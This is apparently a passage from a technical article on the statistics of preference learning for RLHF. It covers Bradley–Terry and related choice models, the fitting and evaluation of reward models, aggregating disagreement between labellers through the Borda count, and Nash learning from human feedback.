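- **Odds multiply.** If the odds of C over B are 2.72 to 1 and those of B over A are also 2.72 to 1, then the odds of C over A must be 2.72² ≈ 7.39 to 1. Any model in which this holds for all triples is a Bradley–Terry model.
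- **Only the number of wins matters.** Suppose that the comparisons played and each item's total wins contain everything the data can tell us about strengths. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so it must leave the likelihood unchanged too. This again forces the odds to multiply.
- **Maximum entropy.** Among all win probabilities under which each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest entropy. Roughly speaking, they add the fewest assumptions beyond the totals.
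- **A shared test.** Two candidates sit a test, and each passes with a probability that is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. If exactly one passes, the probability that it is the first is σ of the difference in their abilities, whatever the difficulty.

These derivations make Bradley–Terry a sensible default, but they are weaker evidence about people than you might expect from how many there are. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that several of the axiomatic derivations are close to restatements of the same idea. The maximum entropy argument makes no psychological assumptions, so it isn't evidence about whether labellers behave as the model predicts.

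### What choices can identify

The formulas depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C predict the same choices as 10, 11 and 12. The constant can differ between prompts because people compare responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt has reward 5 and a response to another has reward 3, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the first is better. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response removes the ambiguity.

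The comparisons also have to link the responses. Hamilton and colleagues require that, however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. If C had won all its comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as C's estimated reward increased, so no finite estimate would maximise it.

The scale of the rewards comes from the noise. A standard Gumbel variable has a variance of π²/6 ≈ 1.64 (here π is the number, not a policy), by the formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*. If the noise were twice as wide, the win probability would be σ((r − r')/2), and rewards of 0, 2 and 4 would predict the choices that 0, 1 and 2 predict now. With standard noise, a reward difference of 1 means that labellers prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. It does not measure how much anybody benefits, and more consistent labellers produce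 larger differences even if they care no more about the outcome. The scale matters in RLHF, which weighs the reward against a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The exact shape of the noise matters less for pairs. Suppose C beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats A equally often. The logistic formula predicts that C beats A 88.1% of the time, and Thurstone's formula with independent noise predicts 89.1%. Telling the two apart would take thousands of comparisons, which is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' remark that the fitted models are usually very similar.

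### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In Luce's formula, the ratio between the shares of two options does not depend on which other options are offered. C is chosen 2.72 times as often as B whether or not A is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960.

His objection is best known through an example about buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the other half to divide between the buses. But IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus passengers at 1 to 1, and since the two buses are equally attractive, the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option.

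The same happens with responses. Suppose half of the labellers prefer a short answer and half a detailed one, and we add a copy of the detailed answer with one comma changed. The short answer should keep its share of 1/2, and the two detailed answers should get 1/4 each. Multinomial logit instead gives all three answers 1/3, because it assumes independent noise. The copy gets its own draw of ε, and so another chance to beat the short answer, although someone who prefers the short answer to the original will almost certainly prefer it to the copy too.

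Near-identical responses are a realistic worry for chatbots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that they may be quite common, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts to RLHF the old voting-theory requirement that adding duplicates of a candidate should not change who wins.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed in *RLHF and IIA* that the error can reverse a learned reward. They trained reward models on choices among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 answers tended to be concise, while the GPT-4 answers tended to be more informative. The learned reward was higher for GPT-3.5's answers even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's.

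Suppose 60% of people prefer informative answers and choose at random among three of them, while the other 40% choose the only concise answer. Each informative answer gets 20% of the choices, so the logit model gives the concise answer a reward higher by log(40/20) ≈ 0.69. With only one answer of each kind, the informative answer is chosen 60% of the time and its reward is higher by log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. Xu and colleagues accordingly say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual form of RLHF, which fits the reward to pairs. It becomes a danger when developers change the format of the question or the training algorithm.

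### Probit and nested logit

The probit model uses Thurstone's normal noise and can account for near-copies by giving their noise a high correlation ρ. With independent noise, three equally good options are each chosen a third of the time by symmetry, even if two are near-copies. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) developed a version of probit that allows such correlations and is free of IIA.

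Nested logit keeps the Gumbel formulas but puts similar options into groups, or nests. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* applied this to housing. Within a nest, choices follow the logit formula with every reward divided by a number λ between 0 and 1. The choice between the nest and the other options also follows the logit formula, with the nest treated as a single option whose reward is λ log Σ exp(r/λ), where the sum is over its members. For two copies with reward 0, this is λ log 2. The short answer, also with reward 0, gets a share of 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is 1/3 at λ = 1 and approaches 1/2 as λ approaches 0.

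| Model | Short answer | Each detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probit, independent noise | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Probit, correlation 0.9 between the copies | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| What we would expect for exact copies | 50% | 25% |

Correlated probit has no simple formula for choice probabilities when there are more than two options, and in 1976 McFadden considered the calculation impractical for more than four. The correlations are also hard to learn. Thurstone had already seen that if every pair of items has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observations. Nested logit avoids this problem only if someone decides in advance which options belong together, which is easy for buses but harder for open-ended text.

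Both models also make a prediction that can be tested with pairwise comparisons alone. When two options share most of their noise, the shared part cancels in a direct comparison, so the choice depends more on the real difference between them. In nested logit, the win probability within a nest is σ((r − r')/λ), so choices between similar options should be more lopsided than Bradley–Terry predicts.

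Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes between them that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. In Thurstone's model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the two models' noise, assuming the noise of unrelated models is uncorrelated. The ratio falls to 1.19 when each tie counts as half a win.

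They also tested menus of three answers, with language models as judges. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two raised the log-odds of choosing the remaining answer over the copied one by 0.10. If the copies were exact and the answers equally good, the bus example would predict a rise of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Within individual prompts, the average rise was 0.03, and its interval included zero. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, which does not violate IIA within any single choice.

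These results concern scores for whole models, averaged over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to a given prompt. Two responses sampled from the same policy are often nearly identical, so the same bias could well arise in reward models. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in human comparisons of summaries and found log-odds 1.17 times as large for pairs from the same policy. The effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, and they regard the question as open.

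## Reward models: estimating a reward from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probabilities of the labels when the rewards are known, but in reward modelling we have the labels and must estimate the rewards. If each item appears in enough comparisons, it can have its own parameter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where 1.7 million comparisons ranked 130 models, over 26,000 comparisons for each. In a typical preference dataset, however, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own parameter, the estimated rewards of the winners would rise without limit, and we would learn nothing about new responses.

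The reward therefore has to be a function of the text. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which produces the logits, with one that has a single output. This new layer takes a list of numbers φ(x,y), called features, that represents the prompt and response together. The list is often the network's internal state at the token that ends the response. According to Liu and colleagues, it has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), and training usually adjusts the rest of the network along with the weights θ.

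### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt x with winner y_w and loser y_l, let d = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). The loss is the negative log-probability of the label under Bradley–Terry:

ℓ = −log σ(d)

Since the derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d), the gradient is

∇ℓ = −σ(−d) [∇r(x,y_w) − ∇r(x,y_l)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. The size of the change depends on σ(−d), the probability the model assigned to the opposite label.

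| Reward difference d | Loss | Weight σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (confidently right) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model gets confidently wrong thus counts about twenty times as much as one that it gets confidently right. Some of these errors are the model's and some are the labeller's, and the loss treats both alike. When many people label the same pair, their opposing pushes on d balance. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first response, then at d = 1 there are 73 upward pushes of 0.27 and 27 downward pushes of 0.73, which total about 19.7 in each direction.

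Ouyang and colleagues split each of InstructGPT's rankings into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that this works, but that maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when there are many rankings. In the paper's simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of 9 items than for rankings of 4.

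### One gradient step

If the features are fixed and training adjusts only θ, then d = θ·[φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)], and fitting the reward model is logistic regression on feature differences. In the running example, let the first feature be 1 if the response is polite and the second be 1 if it offers a new deadline. A (the curt reply) has features (0, 0), B (the plain apology) has (1, 0) and C (the apology with a deadline) has (1, 1). The weights θ = (1, 1) give the true rewards 0, 1 and 2.

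Suppose the current weights are (−1, 1), so that the model wrongly penalises politeness, and the data consist of two comparisons.

1. C beat B. The feature difference is (0, 1), so d = 1 and the weight is σ(−1) = 0.27.

2. B beat A. The feature difference is (1, 0), so d = −1 and the weight is σ(1) = 0.73.

3. The average gradient is −½ [0.27 × (0, 1) + 0.73 × (1, 0)] ≈ −(0.37, 0.13).

4. With a step size of 1, the new weights are (−0.63, 1.13).

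The average loss falls from 0.81 to 0.67, and most of the change is in the politeness weight, where the model was wrong. The difference between the rewards of C and A also rises, from 0 to 0.5, although nobody compared those two responses. Shared features let the model score responses that no labeller has seen.

### What the comparisons cover

Zhu and colleagues ask how accurate the fitted weights are after n comparisons. They assume that the true reward is θ*·φ(x,y) for known features and that labels follow Bradley–Terry. Write xᵢ for the feature difference in comparison i, k for the number of features and θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

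√( (1/n) Σ [(θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ]² ) ≤ C √( (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

where C is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs that people compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The number γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow, about 0.2 for a difference of 1 and 0.007 for a difference of 5. It appears because labellers nearly always agree about very unequal responses, so their labels carry little information about the size of the gap.

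The bound covers only the directions in which the compared responses differ. If labellers only compare B with C, every feature difference is (0, 1). The weight on the deadline becomes accurate, but the weight on politeness and the reward of A relative to the others could be anything.

This matters because a policy trained on the reward looks for the response with the highest estimate, which may be high only because the estimate is bad. Zhu and colleagues prove the point with four responses, for which two features are enough here:

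| Response | Features | True reward with θ* = (−1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| E | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0 |
| G | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between D and E, and the remaining one is between E and F. E wins against F with probability 0.27. If it does, the estimate of the first weight is positive, and D or E appears to be the best response, although they are the two worst. Choosing either gives a reward at least 1 lower than choosing G. More comparisons of D with E don't improve the estimate of the first weight, because D and E have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n > 1.

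Their remedy is pessimism, which means considering all weights θ that are statistically compatible with the data, giving each policy the lowest expected reward that any of them implies, and picking the policy for which this worst case is highest. As long as the true weights are among the compatible ones, D's worst case is no better than its true reward of −0.9, while F's is exactly 0 because its features are zero. The pessimistic choice is therefore F or G, which loses at most 0.1 in reward, and this loss too disappears as the D–E comparisons determine the second weight more precisely. In general, the guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires only that the comparisons cover the responses of the best policy, whereas an error about any response can lead the plain estimate to a bad policy.

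The method needs a set of compatible weights, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty of RLHF as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy's responses similar to those in the data. Their theory also assumes fixed features. For rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, their error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

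### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that pessimism is unnecessary when the objective includes the KL penalty. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that is optimal for that estimate under the penalty. "Greedy" here means using the estimate without adjusting it for uncertainty, and the policy is still stochastic.

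In each round of the online version, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label and refits the reward. The total shortfall after T rounds grows like log T, compared with √T in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a fixed dataset, getting within ε of the optimum requires on the order of 1/ε comparisons, compared with 1/ε².

The proof relies on the penalty limiting how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any such reward gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. At β = 1, an error in the reward can make a response at most about 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a bad estimate for a rare response does little damage.

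This doesn't contradict the result from Zhu and colleagues, whose policy maximises the estimated reward without a penalty. The two results also measure success differently, because the shortfall in Wu and colleagues' theorem includes the penalty. The offline result still requires the data to cover the optimal policy, which under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference policy might give, including D and E in the example.

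Wu and colleagues' online bound for general preferences, of which Bradley–Terry is a special case, also depends on β. It contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When β is small, and the penalty therefore weak, the theorem gives little reason to drop pessimism in practice.

### Is the order enough?

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often each response wins, as well as how the responses rank. Sun and colleagues argue that predicting the frequencies is often unnecessary. To pick the best of several responses, the learned reward only has to put them in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property.

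They propose a simpler method that treats each response as a separate training example labelled "won" or "lost". Any standard classifier can learn to predict the label, and its log-odds of winning serve as the reward. If labellers compare A, B and C equally often, the responses win 19%, 50% and 81% of their comparisons, which gives rewards of −1.42, 0 and 1.42. The order is right, but the spacing is 1.42 instead of 1. The order also depends on how the pairs are chosen. If B is compared only with A, and C only with responses as good as itself, B wins 73% of the time and C 50%, so the classifier wrongly ranks B above C.

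Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 runs, using six base models from the Gemma and Llama families and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. An existing reward model labelled the comparisons in place of an annotator, and added noise made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They evaluated each learned reward by best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses (here 500) and selects the one with the highest learned reward. The score was the reward that the labelling model assigned to the selected response.

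The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that (about 16% wrong for InstructGPT, on the rough calculation in the first section). However, simulated annotators make errors according to a formula, and human errors may follow other patterns.

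Best-of-N also supports the argument, because it uses only the order of the rewards, but the spacing between them matters too under RLHF's KL penalty. In the running example, replacing the true rewards with the classifier's would have the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.70. Tuning β easily corrects this, but if a transformation stretches some gaps and shrinks others, no choice of β can undo its effect on the optimal policy.

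The same experiments tested another convention, comparing responses to the same prompt, and found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models. Two random responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. The gain was large when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when the pairs combined the best and worst of ten responses. Comparisons across prompts would also link the reward scales of different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiments don't show whether people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax.

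### Accuracy and reward variance

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate model can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods learn from differences in reward among the policy's own responses, so if all the likely responses receive almost the same reward, the gradient is close to zero.

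The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of r(x,y) when y comes from the current policy. For example, a policy might give responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. One reward model assigns them their true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another assigns 0, 0.01 and 2. Both models rank every pair correctly and span the same range. But the variance is 0.21 under the first and 0.004 under the second, because the second gives A and B almost the same reward and the policy almost never produces C. Training with the second model therefore barely moves the policy from A to B.

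Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly and yet raises the true reward quickly, by giving a high reward to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. And since the variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another. (The last two results assume a policy with a separate parameter for every response.)

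To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, and used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. The reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the differences in the true reward without changing the order of the responses. All the rewards were put on a common scale.

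| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

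Training with the perfectly accurate model with small differences raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. Across all six reward models, four of which are in the table, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

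The negative correlation comes from only six reward models and shouldn't be taken as a general law. The only model with perfect accuracy also had the lowest variance, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one includes. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate reward the true reward levels off sooner and may fall (over-optimisation). For best-of-N sampling, which uses no gradient, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This result fits with Sun and colleagues' case for order consistency, but limits that case to methods like best-of-N.

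### How good current reward models are

Good reward models score close to the maximum on RewardBench, a widely used test made of pairs of responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven models with average scores between 86.7% and 93.6%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Its 1,865 cases cover six areas, including factuality, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. In most cases, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

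Part of the drop probably comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. If a model picks the better of two responses 90% of the time, Luce's formula gives the good response nine times the strength of the bad one. Against three equally bad responses, the model would pick the good one 9/(9 + 3) = 75% of the time. The extra options alone could therefore account for 15 of the 20 points, though real errors needn't follow the formula. Guessing would also score 25% instead of 50%, so a score around 70% on the new test is better than it looks next to scores on the old one.

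It is less clear whether a high score means a better language model after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with downstream performance, but later tests give weaker support. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 with best-of-N results, just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.067).

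*R-Align* (2026) reports a more troubling case with two generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words instead of producing a single number. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. This is only one pair of models, but we would expect such a result from Razin and colleagues' theory, because a benchmark with fixed responses cannot measure how a reward varies over a particular policy's responses.

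Researchers have started to evaluate reward models by more than plain accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converts the four scores in each RewardBench 2 case into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce formula and checks whether they match how often the model is right. The best-calibrated models also tend to be accurate, but the correlation is imperfect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measures accuracy but weights each ranking error by how much it would harm policy gradient training. The weighted accuracy usually predicts the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak.

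## Preferences that no single reward can represent

Zeng and colleagues state that a single reward assumes preferences are complete, meaning that a person can compare any two responses, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃ also prefers y₁ to y₃. Even if every labeller meets both conditions, the group as a whole may not.

### A cycle among three people

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

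| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Person 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Person 3 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Suppose persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. If we ask one of the three at random, each of these preferences has probability 2/3. A reward that reproduced them would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. Changing the formula for the noise doesn't help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that every model that computes win probabilities from a difference in rewards imposes transitivity.

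Suppose the data contain each pair equally often. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so it wins half overall. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. The gap is small enough that one could easily mistake a cycle for ordinary label noise.

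The equal rewards also depend on the equal number of comparisons. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry cannot match the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on how often each response appears in the data. If y₃ appears twice as often as each of the others, the same preferences give y₂ the highest reward, because it usually beats y₃, and y₁ the lowest, because it usually loses to y₃.

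### The Borda count

Disagreement affects the reward even without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks the responses by a voting rule from the 18th century, the Borda count:

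Borda(y) = average over y' of P(y beats y')

The average runs over all the responses, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which means that

average over y' of σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response. If some responses appear more often than others, the average gives them more weight.

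In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the Borda winner differs from the response with the highest average utility. Suppose the three responses are a technical answer, a plain answer and a link to a help page. The technical answer has utility 10 for the 60% of people who can follow it and 0 for the rest. The plain answer has utility 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who can follow the technical one, and 1 for the other 10%. The link has utility 2 for everybody.

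| Response | Average utility | Beats technical | Beats plain | Beats link | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Plain | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Link | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 | 0 |

The technical answer has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the plain answer gets the highest reward because it beats the link so often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that voting theorists have long known the Borda count can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

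Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this. The reward then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule), which puts the technical answer first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, people who favour the technical answer could claim to prefer the link to the plain answer. If just over a sixth of them did so, the plain answer would beat the link less than 80% of the time, and the technical answer would have the highest Borda count.

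### What comparisons leave out

In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from these labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, one of which has utility 0 for everybody. In one population, the other response has utility 3 for half the people and −1 for the rest, an average of 1. In a second population, its utilities are 1 and −3, an average of −1. Half of each population prefers each response, so the two populations produce identical labels, but the response with the higher average utility is different.

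Under mild conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when the deviations are careless errors, but much less so when a response matters greatly to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels would make the chatbot leave the grants out, which would greatly harm the students who need them.

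Halpern and colleagues describe results on how much this missing information can reduce average utility. The reduction is measured by distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case among all utilities that fit the comparisons. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each annotator prefers y to y' with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), so that a larger η means more consistent annotators. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. For reward learning without a KL penalty, the distortion is at least about η and at most of the order of η².

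At η = 10, annotators choose the better of two options about 95% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.3, and the best possible guarantee is a distortion of roughly 5, or a fifth of the achievable utility. This figure is rough because the bounds hold for large η. More consistent annotators make the problem worse because, as Thurstone saw, we can infer how far apart two items are from how inconsistently people choose between them. Asking each annotator for more than one comparison can help, and under some structural assumptions two per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

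### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

If the reward for each response can be set independently, Bradley–Terry at least respects unanimity. When everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda count and so gets the higher reward. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that unanimity can be violated when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, for the logistic loss and a broad family of others. Halpern and colleagues add that later work extended this result to richer classes of reward.

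In a small example, four responses differ in formality and accuracy. For 60% of annotators, the utility of a response is its accuracy plus its formality. For the other 40%, it is accuracy minus formality. Every annotator compares every pair without error.

| Response | Formality | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

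Every annotator values accuracy, so they all prefer response 2 to response 1, which is equally formal but slightly less accurate. But the fitted weights are 0.18 for formality and −0.11 for accuracy, so response 1 gets the higher reward. The other five pairs all split 60–40 according to the annotators' taste for formality. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, whether the gap in formality is 1 or 4, and no weight on formality alone can produce equal differences from such unequal gaps. A negative weight on accuracy makes the differences more equal, because response 4 is both the most formal and the most accurate. The unanimous pair has little influence on the fit because its features barely differ.

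Halpern and colleagues describe the linear case as a special case that is convenient to analyse, and they don't expect perfect unanimity in practice. The result is still worrying because every standard voting rule passes this test.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a preference model, which takes a prompt x and two responses y and y' and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y'|x) that a random person prefers y to y'. The model needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimate doesn't depend on which responses were common in the data.

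Without a reward to maximise, the goal of training has to change. Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that a response from policy π beats one from π'. Nash learning looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ]

This is an equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no other policy beats π* more than half the time. In the three-person cycle, a policy that always gives y₁ loses to y₃ two times out of three, and policies that always give y₂ or y₃ also lose to another response at that rate. The equal mixture of all three wins against y₁ with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2, and likewise against y₂ and y₃, so it is the equilibrium. Where one response beats all the others, as the technical answer does in the earlier example, the equilibrium always gives that response.

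The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the population. Munos and colleagues consider a similar cycle among three groups that make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population. The equilibrium gives the three responses almost exactly those probabilities. A policy that maximises the fitted reward instead gives the same response every time, and switches to another if the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the others. RLHF's KL penalty reduces this contrast, since a tiny difference in reward then changes the policy only a little.

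Average reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, if only some policies are available. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 0.69, and another gives a response with reward 2.20 a third of the time and one with reward 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 0.73, but the first is preferred in 50.5% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can restrict policies in roughly this way.

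Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, about η/2. This is a worst-case result for average utility and does not protect every minority. With only two options, the equilibrium is the majority's choice, so Nash learning would leave out the Pell Grants too.

### Training against an opponent

For each prompt, the current policy π writes a response y and an opponent writes y'. The policy then takes a policy gradient step with the reward

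P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

where τ plays the role of β. RLHF has a fixed target, whereas here the target moves as the opponent changes. Standard methods for such games may circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues therefore use an opponent that is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, an algorithm they call Nash-MD. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), when every response has its own parameter. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with shared parameters, finds a possible instability when a policy trains against itself, and proposes a stabilised version.

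Training against the opponent also takes more compute, because each step needs a second response and sampling from the mixture means running two language models for every token. Mixing their predictions token by token gives a somewhat different distribution from the one in the proof, and Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this to future work.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but it was the best of twelve variants, only five of which won more than half their comparisons with RLHF. The two approaches also used different learned models of preference, and the researchers did not tune the settings of each method. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior.

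### The case for keeping a single reward

The same results give little sign that cycles matter in practice. Munos and colleagues compared fourteen models in pairs, and nearly all the results fit a single ranking. The only cycles are among four models whose win rates against each other lie between 48.8% and 51.2%. These win rates are averages over many prompts, so they could hide cycles on individual prompts, but they give no reason to expect large ones.

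A single reward also takes much less computation to use. Choosing the best of 500 responses takes 500 evaluations with a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 124,750.

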